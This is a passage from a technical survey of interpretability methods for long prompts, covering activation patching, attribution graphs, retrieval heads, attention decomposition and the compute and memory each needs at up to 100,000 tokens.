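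The choice of altered prompt also limits what the experiment can find. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) notes that the altered prompt essentially defines the task. Changing *sixty* to *ninety* reveals the components that carry the number. A component that recognises the question as one about notice periods does the same thing in both runs, so patching it changes nothing. *APP* (2025) notes that heads that always attend to the previous token can be essential to a task even though they behave identically on both prompts. A second altered prompt, with a different question at the end, would reveal some of the components that the first one misses.

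Even a large effect may come from disturbing the model rather than from the information in the patch. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) controls for this by patching from a prompt with the same rule but unrelated tokens, and by patching randomly chosen heads outside the proposed circuit. Both controls are practical on long prompts because they only repeat the patches the researcher has already selected.

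### Searching part of the prompt first

If only a few passages matter, a researcher can find them with little compute and patch only there. AttriBoT, by Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, scores each passage by removing it and measuring how much less likely the model's original response becomes. It scores whole paragraphs first, then tests individual sentences in a text that contains only the highest-scoring paragraphs.

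A 100,000-token document might have 500 paragraphs of ten sentences each. Testing every sentence takes 5,000 runs, or about six hours. Testing the paragraphs first takes 37 minutes, and testing the 50 sentences in the best five paragraphs adds only seconds. Patching every head at each token in the five best sentences, about 100 tokens in total, then involves 27,200 sites, as many as in a 100-token prompt. This takes around ten hours because the model still has to process all the text that follows each patched token.

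AttriBoT can also score with a smaller model from the same family. With this and the other shortcuts, it runs up to 300 times as fast as the plain method.

Token attribution avoids the repeated runs by tracing how information from each input token reaches the output. Most methods do this for one output token at a time, which is slow for a long answer. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu et al., 2026) presents FlashTrace, which handles a whole span of output at once. Each input token contributes the same vector to every output token, scaled by an attention weight, so FlashTrace can add up the weights first and process the vector once. For N tokens of context and M of output, this reduces the work from order M × N to order N. In the paper's experiments, FlashTrace was over 130 times as fast as existing methods.

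When a model reasons before answering, most of the attribution goes to its own reasoning. To trace the answer back to the input, FlashTrace therefore repeats the calculation with the most important reasoning tokens as the new target. Its scores measure how much information a token contributes rather than what would happen if the token changed, so they are more useful for choosing where to patch than for replacing patching.

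A coarse-to-fine search also works on the activations themselves. Kramár and colleagues patch large groups of sites together, then split the groups with the largest effects. At one layer of the reference model, a researcher could patch the residual stream in 100 blocks of 1,000 positions, divide the block with the largest effect into 100 pieces of ten positions, and then test each position in the piece with the largest effect. This takes 210 runs, or about 15 minutes, while patching every position separately takes 100,000 runs.

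All of these searches rely on a group's effect being close to the sum of its parts' effects. On a question-answering dataset, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel found a correlation of 0.97 between paragraph scores and the summed scores of their sentences. The assumption fails when a block contains opposite effects that cancel, or when the document states the same fact in two places. If either mention of the notice period is enough for the model to answer correctly, changing only one has no effect, and the search discards both. It helps to patch in the other direction, by altering both mentions and then restoring one, which should bring back the right answer.

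Components can back each other up in the same way, or the computation can be spread across so many that none stands out. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) had to disable 50 heads in Pythia 1.4B to destroy 80% of its accuracy on a set of simple facts, but only one in Qwen2.5 1.5B, whose heads share keys and values in groups. Most current models also share keys and values this way, so narrow searches might work better than the older results suggest. However, the two models also differ in their training, and the prompts were short.

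*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, describes a three-stage search that partly addresses this problem. The first stage patches each of the 1,152 heads individually. The second patches the highest-ranked heads together, in groups of up to 128 or 256, on new prompt pairs, and the third tests the chosen group on a third set. The second stage can reveal a joint effect among heads that ranked reasonably well alone, but a head that matters only when its backup fails may rank too low in the first stage to be included.

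### Patching at 10,000 tokens

In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) patched Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B on prompts of about 10,000 tokens, in which the models had to count records scattered through essays. They made an altered version of each prompt by replacing the records with ordinary text of the same length. They then patched activations between the two versions in both directions, one layer at a time, at all the record positions together. They did this on 100 prompts per model.

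At the first layer, the swaps changed the relative counting error by 47% to 50%. The effect fell below 5% after layer 23 of 36 in Qwen and layer 18 of 42 in Gemma, which fits with attention having moved the information elsewhere by then. Another experiment tested how the information moved by disabling, at the position where the model gives its answer, 32 Qwen heads that attended strongly to the records. This changed the count by 54.5% on average, compared with 4.0% for disabling random heads in the same layers.

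They also swapped the activations at the answer position between prompts with different counts. With the swap at the last layer, Qwen gave the other prompt's count in 95.8% of cases and Gemma did so in all of them. High rates are expected at this layer because the model computes its next token directly from the swapped vector.

These experiments are feasible because they test few sites. Swapping the record positions at all 36 layers of Qwen, in both directions and on 100 prompts, takes 7,200 runs. Patching each of its 1,152 heads at every position would take 11.5 million runs for a single prompt. Shan and colleagues measured counting accuracy at up to 100,000 tokens in two larger models, but did not patch at that length. When Qwen3 32B answered without reasoning first, it gave the right count for a single record in only 22 of 30 prompts at 100,000 tokens, so a patching study would also have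 to select prompts the model answers correctly.

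## Attribution graphs on long prompts

For one output on one prompt, an attribution graph shows which concepts the model stores at the positions and layers the answer depends on, and how one concept leads to the next. Patching can identify those positions and layers, but not the concepts or the links between them. On a long prompt, a complete graph takes millions of backward passes and can have trillions of edges, so researchers trace only the most influential features. This works if the answer depends on a few passages, but can fail if it depends slightly on each of thousands.

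### From the model to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues first run the original model on the prompt and record the active CLT features and the reconstruction error at every layer and position. They then replace the MLPs with the CLT and add the recorded errors back as constants. Without this correction, the errors compound from layer to layer. They are already fairly large, averaging about 11.5% for the largest CLT of an 18-layer model and 21.7% for the largest CLT of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

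Finally, they freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation factors. The only nonlinear step left is the threshold that determines whether a feature is active. They call the resulting model the local replacement model because it is valid only for that prompt.

Each edge is the source's strength times a weight, as before. Written out in full, the effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is

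A(s → t) = aₛ × Σ_ℓ d_{s,ℓ}ᵀ J_ℓ e_t, for ℓ from ℓ_s to ℓ_t − 1

- ℓ_s and ℓ_t are the layers at which s and t read the residual stream.
- aₛ is the strength of s on this prompt.
- d_{s,ℓ} is the vector that s adds to the MLP output at layer ℓ, for each unit of strength. In a per-layer transcoder, s writes to only one layer, so the sum has one term.
- J_ℓ (a Jacobian) is a table of 2,560 × 2,560 numbers in the reference model. It gives the effect of a change in the residual stream at the source's position, after layer ℓ, on the residual stream at the target's position, where t reads it.
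- e_t is the target's row in the encoder.

J_ℓ sums the contributions of every route from the source to the target. A route that stays in the residual stream leaves the vector unchanged. A route through an attention head multiplies the vector by the head's attention weight and fixed matrix.

Suppose a feature for *sixty* in the contract has a strength of 5, and a head at the end of the prompt gives that token an attention weight of 0.5. If the product of the remaining factors is 0.8, the edge is 5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2. With an attention weight of 0.00001, the edge would be 0.00004.

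One backward pass gives all the edges into one target, so the program doesn't have to compute J_ℓ separately for every pair of features, which would be impractical. The program places e_t at the target's position and layer and carries it backwards through the frozen model. This gives the product J_ℓ e_t for all earlier positions and layers at once. The program then multiplies the result at each source by the source's output vector and strength to get the edge.

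### The size of a complete graph

Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLTs averaged 88 active features per token for the 18-layer model and 235 for Haiku. Assuming 100 active features per token, a complete graph for 100,000 tokens has ten million feature nodes. For the reference model, the graph also has 3.4 million error nodes, one per layer and position, and 100,000 token nodes. Building it takes ten million backward passes, one for each feature node, while error and token nodes need none because they have no incoming edges.

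Ameisen and colleagues write that the computation is linear in the number of active features, which is true for a given prompt length T. But each backward pass also takes longer on a longer prompt, so the total computation grows with T² on short prompts and comes close to T³ on very long ones.

These backward passes take less computation than ordinary ones because they skip the MLPs and the calculation of the attention weights. In the reference model at 100,000 tokens, a pass from the last position and the top layer takes about 7.7 × 10¹⁴ operations, or 1.5 seconds on an H100 at half its peak speed. Most features have fewer layers below them and fewer tokens before them, so the average pass takes about 0.3 seconds.

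| Complete graph in the reference model | T = 100 | T = 10,000 | T = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features, with one backward pass each | 10,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| Error nodes | 3,400 | 340,000 | 3.4 million |
| Average time per backward pass | 0.04 ms | 6 ms | 0.3 s |
| Time for all backward passes | 0.4 s | 1.6 hours | about a month |
| Storage for all pairs of features | 200 MB | 2 TB | 200 TB |

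The times cover arithmetic only, and actual programs are slower, especially on short prompts, which are too small to use a GPU fully. But a model with only five global layers, like Gemma 3 4B, would need about nine days instead of a month at 100,000 tokens. The work can also be split efficiently among GPUs, since features in the same layer don't depend on one another.

The last row allows four bytes for each pair of features. Ten million features form about 5 × 10¹³ pairs, twice the number of possible links calculated earlier.

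Most of those links are tiny because a head's attention weights at any position add up to one, so at most 100 earlier tokens can have a weight of 1% or more. At the end of a 100,000-token prompt, the average weight is 0.00001, and a route through two heads multiplies two such weights. Together, these links can still matter, because 100,000 weights of 0.00001 add up to all of a head's attention.

### Pruning by influence on the output

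Attribution graphs need pruning even for short prompts. Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their influence on the output along all paths. To calculate this, they take the absolute value of each edge weight and divide it by the sum for all edges entering the same node, so that the weights entering each node add up to one.

Suppose the output gets 75% of its input from feature X and 25% from feature Y. A third feature, W, supplies 60% of X's input and 20% of Y's. W's influence on the output is then 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5, even though W has no direct edge to it. The program keeps the highest-ranked nodes that together make up about 80% of the total influence, and then the edges that make up about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph.

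The published pseudocode computes these influences for all pairs of nodes at once. If A is the table of shares, A² contains the paths with two steps, A³ those with three, and so on, and the sum is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The computation for a standard matrix inverse grows with the cube of the number of nodes. With 10,000 nodes, it takes about 10¹² operations, a fraction of a second. With ten million, it takes about 10²¹, or more than three weeks on one H100, and the full square table needs 400 TB. In *CodeCircuit*, He and colleagues call the inversion intractable for large feature spaces and describe ranking nodes with a single backward pass from the output instead. This is much faster, but positive and negative effects can cancel, as in attribution patching.

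The program can get the original ranking with less computation. Only influence on the output matters for pruning, and every edge runs from a lower layer to a higher one, so the program can start at the output and work downwards, passing each node's influence on to its sources in proportion to their shares. This uses every edge once.

Working downwards also avoids the 200 TB of storage, though the computation still takes a month. When the program reaches a feature, it has already processed everything above it, so the feature's influence is final. The program can then run that feature's backward pass, distribute its influence among the sources, and delete the edges. It needs to keep only one running total per node, or 54 MB for 13.5 million nodes. After pruning, it runs a second backward pass for each surviving feature to recover the edges.

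With the default settings, Ameisen and colleagues typically end up with about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, although these factors vary with prompt length. At the same rates, a graph for 100,000 tokens would still have a million feature nodes and 50 billion edges. Stricter pruning makes a graph smaller but less complete, as they show for a short acronym prompt:

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
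|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the share of the important nodes' inputs that the graph accounts for, with both errors and pruned nodes counting against it.

The influence scores correspond reasonably well to what happens in the original model. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in turn and measured the changes in later features, which had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's predictions. Influence also predicted effects on the output better than either a feature's strength or its direct edge. But they froze attention in these tests too, and building graphs took so much computation that even their main evaluation covered only 260 short sequences. The correlation on long prompts could be quite different.

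### Expanding only the most influential nodes

A program that will discard 90% of the nodes can save time by not tracing most of them. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues start from the output and run backward passes only for the nodes that influence it most. They then update their influence estimates, choose the next group, and repeat until they reach a set number of nodes.

In a related method from 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues extended every path by one feature at each step and kept the N paths with the largest effects. This can miss a feature that acts through many weak paths, because no single path ranks high enough. Ameisen and colleagues add up a feature's influence over the paths found so far, which makes them less likely to miss such a feature.

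The number of backward passes no longer depends on T. Expanding 7,500 features at 100,000 tokens would take about 40 minutes if each backward pass took the average time, or three hours if every pass started near the top of the model at the end of the prompt. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image-generating model, uses the same kind of search because running a backward pass for every feature is infeasible. It allows at most 1,000 passes per graph, which takes about 40 minutes on an H100.

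Published studies of language models set similar limits. He et al. used a cap of 8,192 feature nodes. Mao, Zhao et al. (2026) kept at most 4,096 per graph in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, which traces how AI agents store and retrieve facts from earlier conversations.

Mao and colleagues used a benchmark of very long chat histories, but the agents never had a whole history in their prompt. One model call extracts facts from a session, another decides whether to update the stored facts, and a third answers a question using the five most relevant facts. Each call gets its own attribution graph. This is a practical way to study long tasks that an agent already divides into separate calls, but it cannot explain how a model uses 100,000 tokens in a single prompt.

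### When the influence is spread out

A cap does little harm if the answer depends on one clause. The features for *sixty* and for the question about notice periods should rank near the top, and the other 99,900 or so tokens should contribute little.

Now suppose the question is whether the contract generally favours the supplier. Say 200 features near the question each have 0.2% of the influence, and 60,000 features throughout the document each have 0.001%. The first group accounts for 40% of the total and the second for 60%. With a cap of 7,500 features, the graph includes the whole first group but only 7,300 from the second, and covers 47% of the influence. It would need 40,200 features to reach the usual 80%.

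The resulting graph would also be misleading, because it would trace the answer to a few features near the question, perhaps including one for a one-sided agreement, and show little of the evidence that activated them. If the weak features had nearly equal influence, small differences would determine which ones the graph included.

This failure is detectable because Ameisen and colleagues count unexpanded nodes as errors when they estimate influence, so a graph that misses a lot of diffuse influence gets a low completeness score. Each backward pass also gives edges from every earlier feature, including those left out of the graph. A researcher could sum these edges by paragraph before discarding them, which would show that the missing influence came from all over the contract. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) goes further and builds graphs from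 features of whole conversational turns.

It isn't clear how common such diffuse computation is on long prompts. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others, 2025) lists as open questions whether graphs can scale to "thousands or hundreds of thousands of tokens" and whether a few positions would dominate such graphs.

Some evidence suggests that small sets of features miss more in larger models. Mao and colleagues switched off the features that recurred most often in their fact-extraction circuits, and compared the change in the model's top prediction with the change from switching off random features. In Qwen 3 4B, the difference was 0.70 with 10 features and 0.72 with 100, so the first ten accounted for nearly all of it. In the 8B model, it rose from 0.22 to 0.36, which suggests that the computation involves more features. These sets are much smaller than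 a cap of 4,096, and the experiment didn't vary prompt length. Still, a cap chosen on a small model may be too low for a larger one.

Raising the cap doesn't help when a trail ends at an error node, because error nodes have no incoming edges. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The share of influence that comes from errors also depends on the type of dictionary. On one short prompt, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the input tokens with a CLT, compared with 37% with per-layer transcoders, and the rest came from errors. Researchers will probably have to use per-layer transcoders for larger open models, so more of their trails may end at error nodes.

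### Memory and prompt limits in circuit-tracer

Most of the open work on attribution graphs uses *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a library that builds the graphs, displays them, and lets users test them by changing features. Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models, and they tested models with up to 14 billion parameters. They also warn that the table of edges can become "prohibitively large" on long inputs.

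The package page for *circuit-tracer* 0.5.0, a release from a fork of the main project, lists several ways to save memory. Users can move parts of the model to CPU memory or disk, load encoders and decoders only when needed, and change how many backward passes run together. The default limit on feature nodes is 7,500.

Moving weights to disk is mainly useful for large dictionaries. Hanna and colleagues say that *circuit-tracer* keeps decoders on disk by default because transcoders are often much larger than the model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* recommends 3 TB of disk space for its experiments. But dictionary size doesn't depend on prompt length, so moving weights to disk saves no more memory on a long prompt than on a short one.

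The batch size matters much more on long prompts. With the default batch of 256 backward passes, the gradients at a single layer of the reference model take up 131 MB for 100 tokens and 131 GB for 100,000, which is more than the 80 GB of memory on an H100. With a batch of 32, the gradients for 100,000 tokens would take up about 16 GB.

The cap may not save enough memory by itself. Each expanded feature can have edges from up to 13.5 million nodes, including error nodes. Storing all these edges for 7,500 features would take about 400 GB at four bytes per edge. Keeping only the 1,000 strongest edges per feature, with four more bytes per edge to identify the source, would reduce this to 60 MB.

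The package page doesn't give a maximum prompt length. In practice, it depends on the model, the dictionary, the GPU and these settings. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) announced that Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs that uses the library, would accept at most 64 tokens for Qwen 3 4B. Lin planned to raise this limit after some memory improvements. The same update added horizontal scrolling for graphs of more than 16 tokens because the display was getting crowded.

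### The time it takes to read a graph

Attribution graphs would be hard to understand even if they were faster to compute. Ameisen and colleagues report that a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. They write that their graphs "require considerable time and effort to understand", and that their published accounts simplify them. The post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* quotes an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to analyse a single prompt.

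If a reader can interpret 500 nodes in two hours, the million feature nodes left after pruning a complete graph for 100,000 tokens would take 4,000 hours, or about two working years. A graph capped at 7,500 nodes would have about 750 after pruning and take around three hours. The cap therefore matters as much for reading time as for computation. Features on a long prompt may take longer to interpret, because the reader has to check them against a much longer text.

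Much of the work is grouping similar features into supernodes, such as three features that all respond to the word *digital*. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this by clustering, but found no method that worked for all the groupings they needed. Their manual groups also depend on the question, since two features that have the same role on one prompt may have different roles on another.

Birardi and Paulo (2026) automate part of this in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*. They test each feature on a small set of short prompts about chosen concepts and use fixed rules to group features that respond alike. They checked the groups by swapping one entity for another in 45,596 interventions on Gemma 2 2B, and the groups had the predicted effects in all four factual domains. The probe prompts stay short however long the original prompt is, so the work per feature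 should not grow with T. But someone still has to choose the concepts to test, which is harder for a 300-page contract than for a question about a state capital.

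## Explaining and storing attention patterns

Attribution graphs use frozen attention patterns, so they can't explain why a head attended to one token rather than another. In the contract example, a graph could trace the answer *sixty* to a clause near the beginning but couldn't explain how the model found that clause among 100,000 tokens, which is the hard part of the task.

### What frozen attention leaves out

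Ameisen and colleagues use the prompt *I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt* to illustrate what an attribution graph leaves out. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt with *Sally*, and the graph has strong edges to the output from features for *Sally* on the earlier token. These edges show that the model wrote *Sally* because *Sally* appeared earlier, but they don't explain why it chose *Sally* over the ten other words that also appeared earlier. The usual explanation is induction, in which an attention head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies it. The current word is *Aunt*, and *Sally* came after the previous *Aunt*. The graph doesn't show the match between the two occurrences of *Aunt* because it takes place inside the attention pattern.

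Their second example is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer back to features on the tokens of option B, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. They investigated manually and found three features that are active on correct options and affect the answer. They write that in many cases the missing attention makes their graphs "essentially useless".

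A reader can guess the mechanism for *Aunt Sally* without a graph. Guessing is much harder with 100,000 tokens, because there may be dozens of clauses about periods of days and the head could have attended to any of them.

### Heads that find a passage

Some heads specialise in this kind of search. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) named them retrieval heads in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, and found them with needle-in-a-haystack tests, which hide a short sentence (the needle) in a long irrelevant text and ask the model to repeat it. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) gives the score that identifies these heads. A head gets credit for a needle token if it attends most strongly to that token as the model writes the same token. A head that gets credit for six tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.6 on that text. Heads whose average score exceeds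 a threshold count as retrieval heads.

Retrieval heads typically make up less than 5% of all heads, according to *DySCO* (2026). Most other heads attend mainly to nearby tokens. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) recounts that masking retrieval heads made models much less accurate about facts in long texts, while masking other heads did not. Wu and colleagues also found that fine-tuned versions of a model use the same retrieval heads as the original, so researchers may not have to search for them again in each version.

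Newer work suggests that a fixed list of retrieval heads misses many heads that copy only at some steps. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded which heads copied from the needle at each step of the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads copied at an average step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads copied at least once. The overlap between the heads copying at a given step and the 20 heads that scored highest on average was only 0.35 (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either).

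Lin and colleagues also masked the heads that were retrieving at each step, which reduced accuracy far more than masking the same number of heads from the fixed list. They conclude that the heads active at a given step are irreplaceable. The comparison is somewhat biased toward this conclusion, because they chose those heads for attending to the token the model was about to write. Still, a researcher with a long prompt should probably look for the retrieval heads on that prompt instead of relying on a published list.

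A short list can still be very useful for locating a passage. In *HeadMem*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose 16 heads in Llama 3.1 8B and used their attention scores to select 2,048 tokens from texts of 128,000 tokens. The selected tokens included the answer to 80.9% of the questions in their development set, compared with 69.3% for BM25, a standard keyword search. They computed the heads' keys before any question existed, and the model read each question without the text, so much of the search must depend on a fairly direct match between question and passage.

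Ma and colleagues describe these as token-matching heads. In the contract, they could match the words *notice period* in the question with the same words in the clause. But the method beat BM25 by 24 points on texts of 8,000 tokens in which the question and the needle had no words in common, so matching identical words can't fully explain its results.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

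Finding the right head still leaves open which concepts it matched. Before a head computes its attention weights, it gives each pair of tokens a score:

score = x_qᵀ W x_k

Here x_q is the vector at the query position, where the head is reading from, and x_k is the vector at the key position, the token it might attend to. W is a fixed table of numbers that combines the head's query and key weights. If an SAE rewrites both vectors as sums of features, multiplying out gives

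score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ a′ⱼ (dᵢᵀ W dⱼ) + terms for constants and reconstruction errors

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i at the query position and a′ⱼ is the strength of feature j at the key position. Each term in the double sum belongs to one pair of features. Suppose a feature for questions about notice periods has a strength of 4 at the end of the contract prompt, and a feature for notice clauses has a strength of 3 on *sixty*. If dᵢᵀ W dⱼ is 0.5, this pair adds 4 × 3 × 0.5 = 6 to the score.

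Ameisen and colleagues had suggested this approach but warned of a "quadratic explosion in complexity". With 50 active features per token, each head has 2,500 feature pairs for every pair of tokens. A 100,000-token prompt therefore has 12.5 trillion feature pairs per head, or 3.4 quadrillion across the reference model's 272 heads.

Few questions require computing every feature pair. To explain what one head attended to from the last position, a program needs only that position's 50 features and the five million on the key side. These form 250 million pairs, which take about 1.3 × 10¹¹ operations to compute, or less than a millisecond on an H100 at half its peak speed. Storing the results at four bytes per pair takes 1 GB. Even on a long prompt, computing the pairs for a few heads and positions is easier than choosing those heads and positions and interpreting the results.

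### Following individual heads through a graph

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, built this decomposition into attribution graphs. They first had to work out which heads were responsible for each edge, which is hard because an edge between transcoder features several layers apart can run through many sequences of heads. With eight heads per layer, a path can pass through one of the heads or stay in the residual stream, so it has nine options at each layer. Across ten layers, that gives about 3.5 billion paths, not counting the different tokens at which a path could stop on the way.

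They avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. A path can then use at most one head per edge, and a head's contribution to the edge is

aₛ aₜ (vₜᵀ Oₕ Vₕ vₛ) × attentionₕ

The vectors vₛ and vₜ are the directions of the source and target features, Vₕ and Oₕ are the matrices head h uses to read and write information, and attentionₕ is the head's attention weight between the two tokens. The drawback is that edges through the MLPs, which were linear with transcoders, no longer are, so they may hold only for inputs very close to the prompt. Two alternatives that replaced or decomposed the attention layers' outputs had larger reconstruction errors, and error nodes dominated their graphs.

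The method reveals two steps in how the model predicts *Sally* after the second *Aunt*. At the first *Sally*, some heads combine query-side features for first names with key-side features for titles such as *Aunt* or *Mr.*, and mark *Sally* as the name of an aunt. At the second *Aunt*, other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the key side of the relevant heads, the model stopped predicting *Sally* and gave generic aunt names instead.

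They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to get this effect. Other heads seemed to compensate, since freezing their attention patterns cut the number needed by more than half. The same backup problem makes individual patches misleading, and backup heads have more places to attend to when a long document repeats its facts.

In the multiple-choice example, the heads generally tended to attend to correct answers, especially when the context called for choosing an option. Moving the "correct answer" features to option A or C changed the model's answer to that option. However, error nodes hid much of how the model had computed those features.

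A high score doesn't explain a high attention weight by itself, because the weights for all earlier tokens have to add up to one. If every other token scores 0, a token needs a score of about 4.6 to get half of the attention on a 100-token prompt, and about 11.5 on a prompt of 100,000. On the longer prompt, either the match has to be much stronger or other feature pairs have to push the other tokens' scores well below zero. Kamath and colleagues can compute those scores too, but they have no automatic way to find the important negative effects, so a person has to check the tokens by hand, which is feasible for five tokens but not for 99,999.

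Their basic formula also omits position. Most current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys by angles that depend on each token's position, so the same two features can produce different attention scores at different distances. If an amended contract states the notice period twice, a head might attend more to the later clause only because it is closer to the question, and feature pairs alone would not show this.

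Other methods simplify the interaction instead of listing every pair. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for a few shared directions along which queries and keys align to produce high scores. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns feature interactions into readable rules, such as one that makes an output more likely when two features appear in a certain order.

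### Tracing attention without a dictionary

ACC++, a method that Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, introduced, explains attention without SAEs or transcoders. It starts from the table W and rewrites it with a singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a table into simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part pairs a query-side direction uₖ with a key-side direction vₖ and has weight σₖ. The score is the sum of the terms (x_qᵀuₖ) σₖ (vₖᵀx_k). A term is large when the vector at the query position, x_q, points along uₖ and the vector at the key position, x_k, points along vₖ.

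ACC++ splits the vector at each position into the token's initial vector and what each earlier head and MLP added to it. It treats each combination of a component and a direction as a candidate signal and ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight. It then removes them one at a time, recomputing the weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates form the explanation, and ACC++ repeats the procedure for the heads that produced them, tracing backwards through the model using a single forward pass.

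ACC++ recomputes the real attention weights, so it accounts for competition between tokens. It also handles rotary position embeddings by applying the rotations to the vectors first. Its circuits are much smaller than those of the method it replaces. On a task in which Gemma 2 2B must identify which of two people received something, the average circuit had 87 nodes and 215 edges, compared with 688 and 7,086 for the older method.

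The number of candidates per component doesn't grow with the prompt. A head in the 18th layer of the reference model has 154 earlier components and up to 256 directions, which gives up to about 39,000 candidates at one position. The key side needs more memory because removing a signal there can also change the competing keys. Storing every candidate's contribution at 100,000 tokens would take about 8 GB per head, which is feasible for the few heads that find a clause.

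Franco and colleagues tested ACC++ only on short prompts. Longer prompts would probably expose a different limitation, because ACC++ explains one large attention weight at a time. If a head spreads its attention over thousands of tokens, no single weight accounts for what it read. ACC++ also doesn't trace signals back through MLPs, so it can identify an MLP that sent a signal but not what caused the MLP to send it.

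The signals are also harder to interpret than their small number suggests. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal, then tested whether the description fit the contexts with the highest activation better than random contexts. The descriptions passed for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 but only 31% in Gemma 2 2B. This is a fairly low standard for an explanation, since passing shows only that a signal is more than noise.

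### How much memory the patterns take

All of these methods need attention weights, but saving every weight for a prompt of 100,000 tokens takes 5.44 TB, because the reference model has 272 attention patterns and each takes 20 GB. Rosser and colleagues report 3.84 TB for the same model and prompt length, which doesn't follow from their own figures.

Both totals treat every layer as global, but 29 of Gemma 3 4B's layers are local. A pattern in a local layer takes only about 205 MB if a program stores just the usable weights. The five global layers then account for nearly all of the memory.

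| Memory for attention patterns | T = 10,000 | T = 100,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One global pattern | 200 MB | 20 GB | 2 TB |
| All 272 patterns, every layer global | 54 GB | 5.44 TB | 544 TB |
| The same with 5 global and 29 local layers | 13 GB | 848 GB | 80 TB |

Half of each global table is unused because tokens can't attend to later ones. Leaving out that half would reduce the 848 GB to about 450 GB.

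A researcher rarely has to store whole attention patterns. The queries and keys of the reference model take up 27.9 GB at 100,000 tokens, and a program can recompute any part of any pattern from them. The last row of each pattern shows what a head attended to from the last position, and these rows total 54 MB for all 272 heads. They may be enough when the answer is one word, but heads may also have copied information to earlier tokens from elsewhere in the document. Tracing those steps requires more rows, and without some way to search them, a researcher would have to look through billions of attention weights.

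### Stream's search for important links

Stream, a method by Rosser and colleagues, searches for the strongest links without calculating all the others. It divides the prompt into blocks of, say, 32 tokens (about a sentence) and keeps a fixed number k of earlier blocks for each block of queries.

Take k = 32 and a prompt of 100,000 tokens, which has 3,125 blocks. For a query block at the end of the prompt, Stream does the following:

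1. It divides the 3,125 key blocks into 32 ranges of about 98 blocks each.
2. It splits each range in half, which gives 64 ranges.
3. It scores each of these by comparing the query block with the first key block in the range, using the highest match between any two of their tokens.
4. It keeps the 32 ranges with the highest scores and splits them again, until each range is a single block.

This takes seven rounds and about 450 comparisons, instead of the 3,125 needed to check every block. Since the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of T, the total computation grows with T log T instead of T². The result for the whole prompt is a list of about 100,000 block numbers per head. At four bytes each, they take up 400 KB, which is 50,000 times smaller than the 20 GB pattern. The list keeps about 2% of the possible links.

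Judging a range by its first block is risky when the answer is in a single sentence. After the first split, a range covers about 49 blocks, or nearly 1,600 tokens. If the notice clause is in the twentieth block and the first block is about delivery dates, Stream may discard the whole range before comparing the question with the clause.

To guard against this, Stream runs the model with only the selected links and searches for the smallest k at which the first two generated tokens stay the same. In tests of this rule, the model usually reproduced its whole original output once those two tokens matched. Stream keeps all links in the first three layers, because attention there is more spread out and pruning it damages the output. In the reference model, the attention patterns for those three layers take up 480 GB at 100,000 tokens, so a program would have to recompute them when needed instead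 of storing them.

Checking the first two tokens of the answer is a reasonable test if the answer is *sixty days*. But if the question is whether the contract favours the supplier, the answer might begin with *The contract* whatever the model concludes, so a very small k could pass the test and still omit the evidence behind the conclusion.

### Tests up to 20,000 tokens

Rosser and colleagues first applied Stream to the written reasoning of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, at lengths of 3,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens. They looked for thought anchors, steps in the reasoning that strongly influence what follows and tend to attract much attention from later text. Stream removed 97% to 99% of the links while preserving the first two output tokens, and the passages that attracted the most attention in the full patterns still stood out. In longer traces, these included passages in which the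 model planned, checked itself or dealt with uncertainty. But the heads that best revealed such passages differed between lengths and became harder to identify as the text grew.

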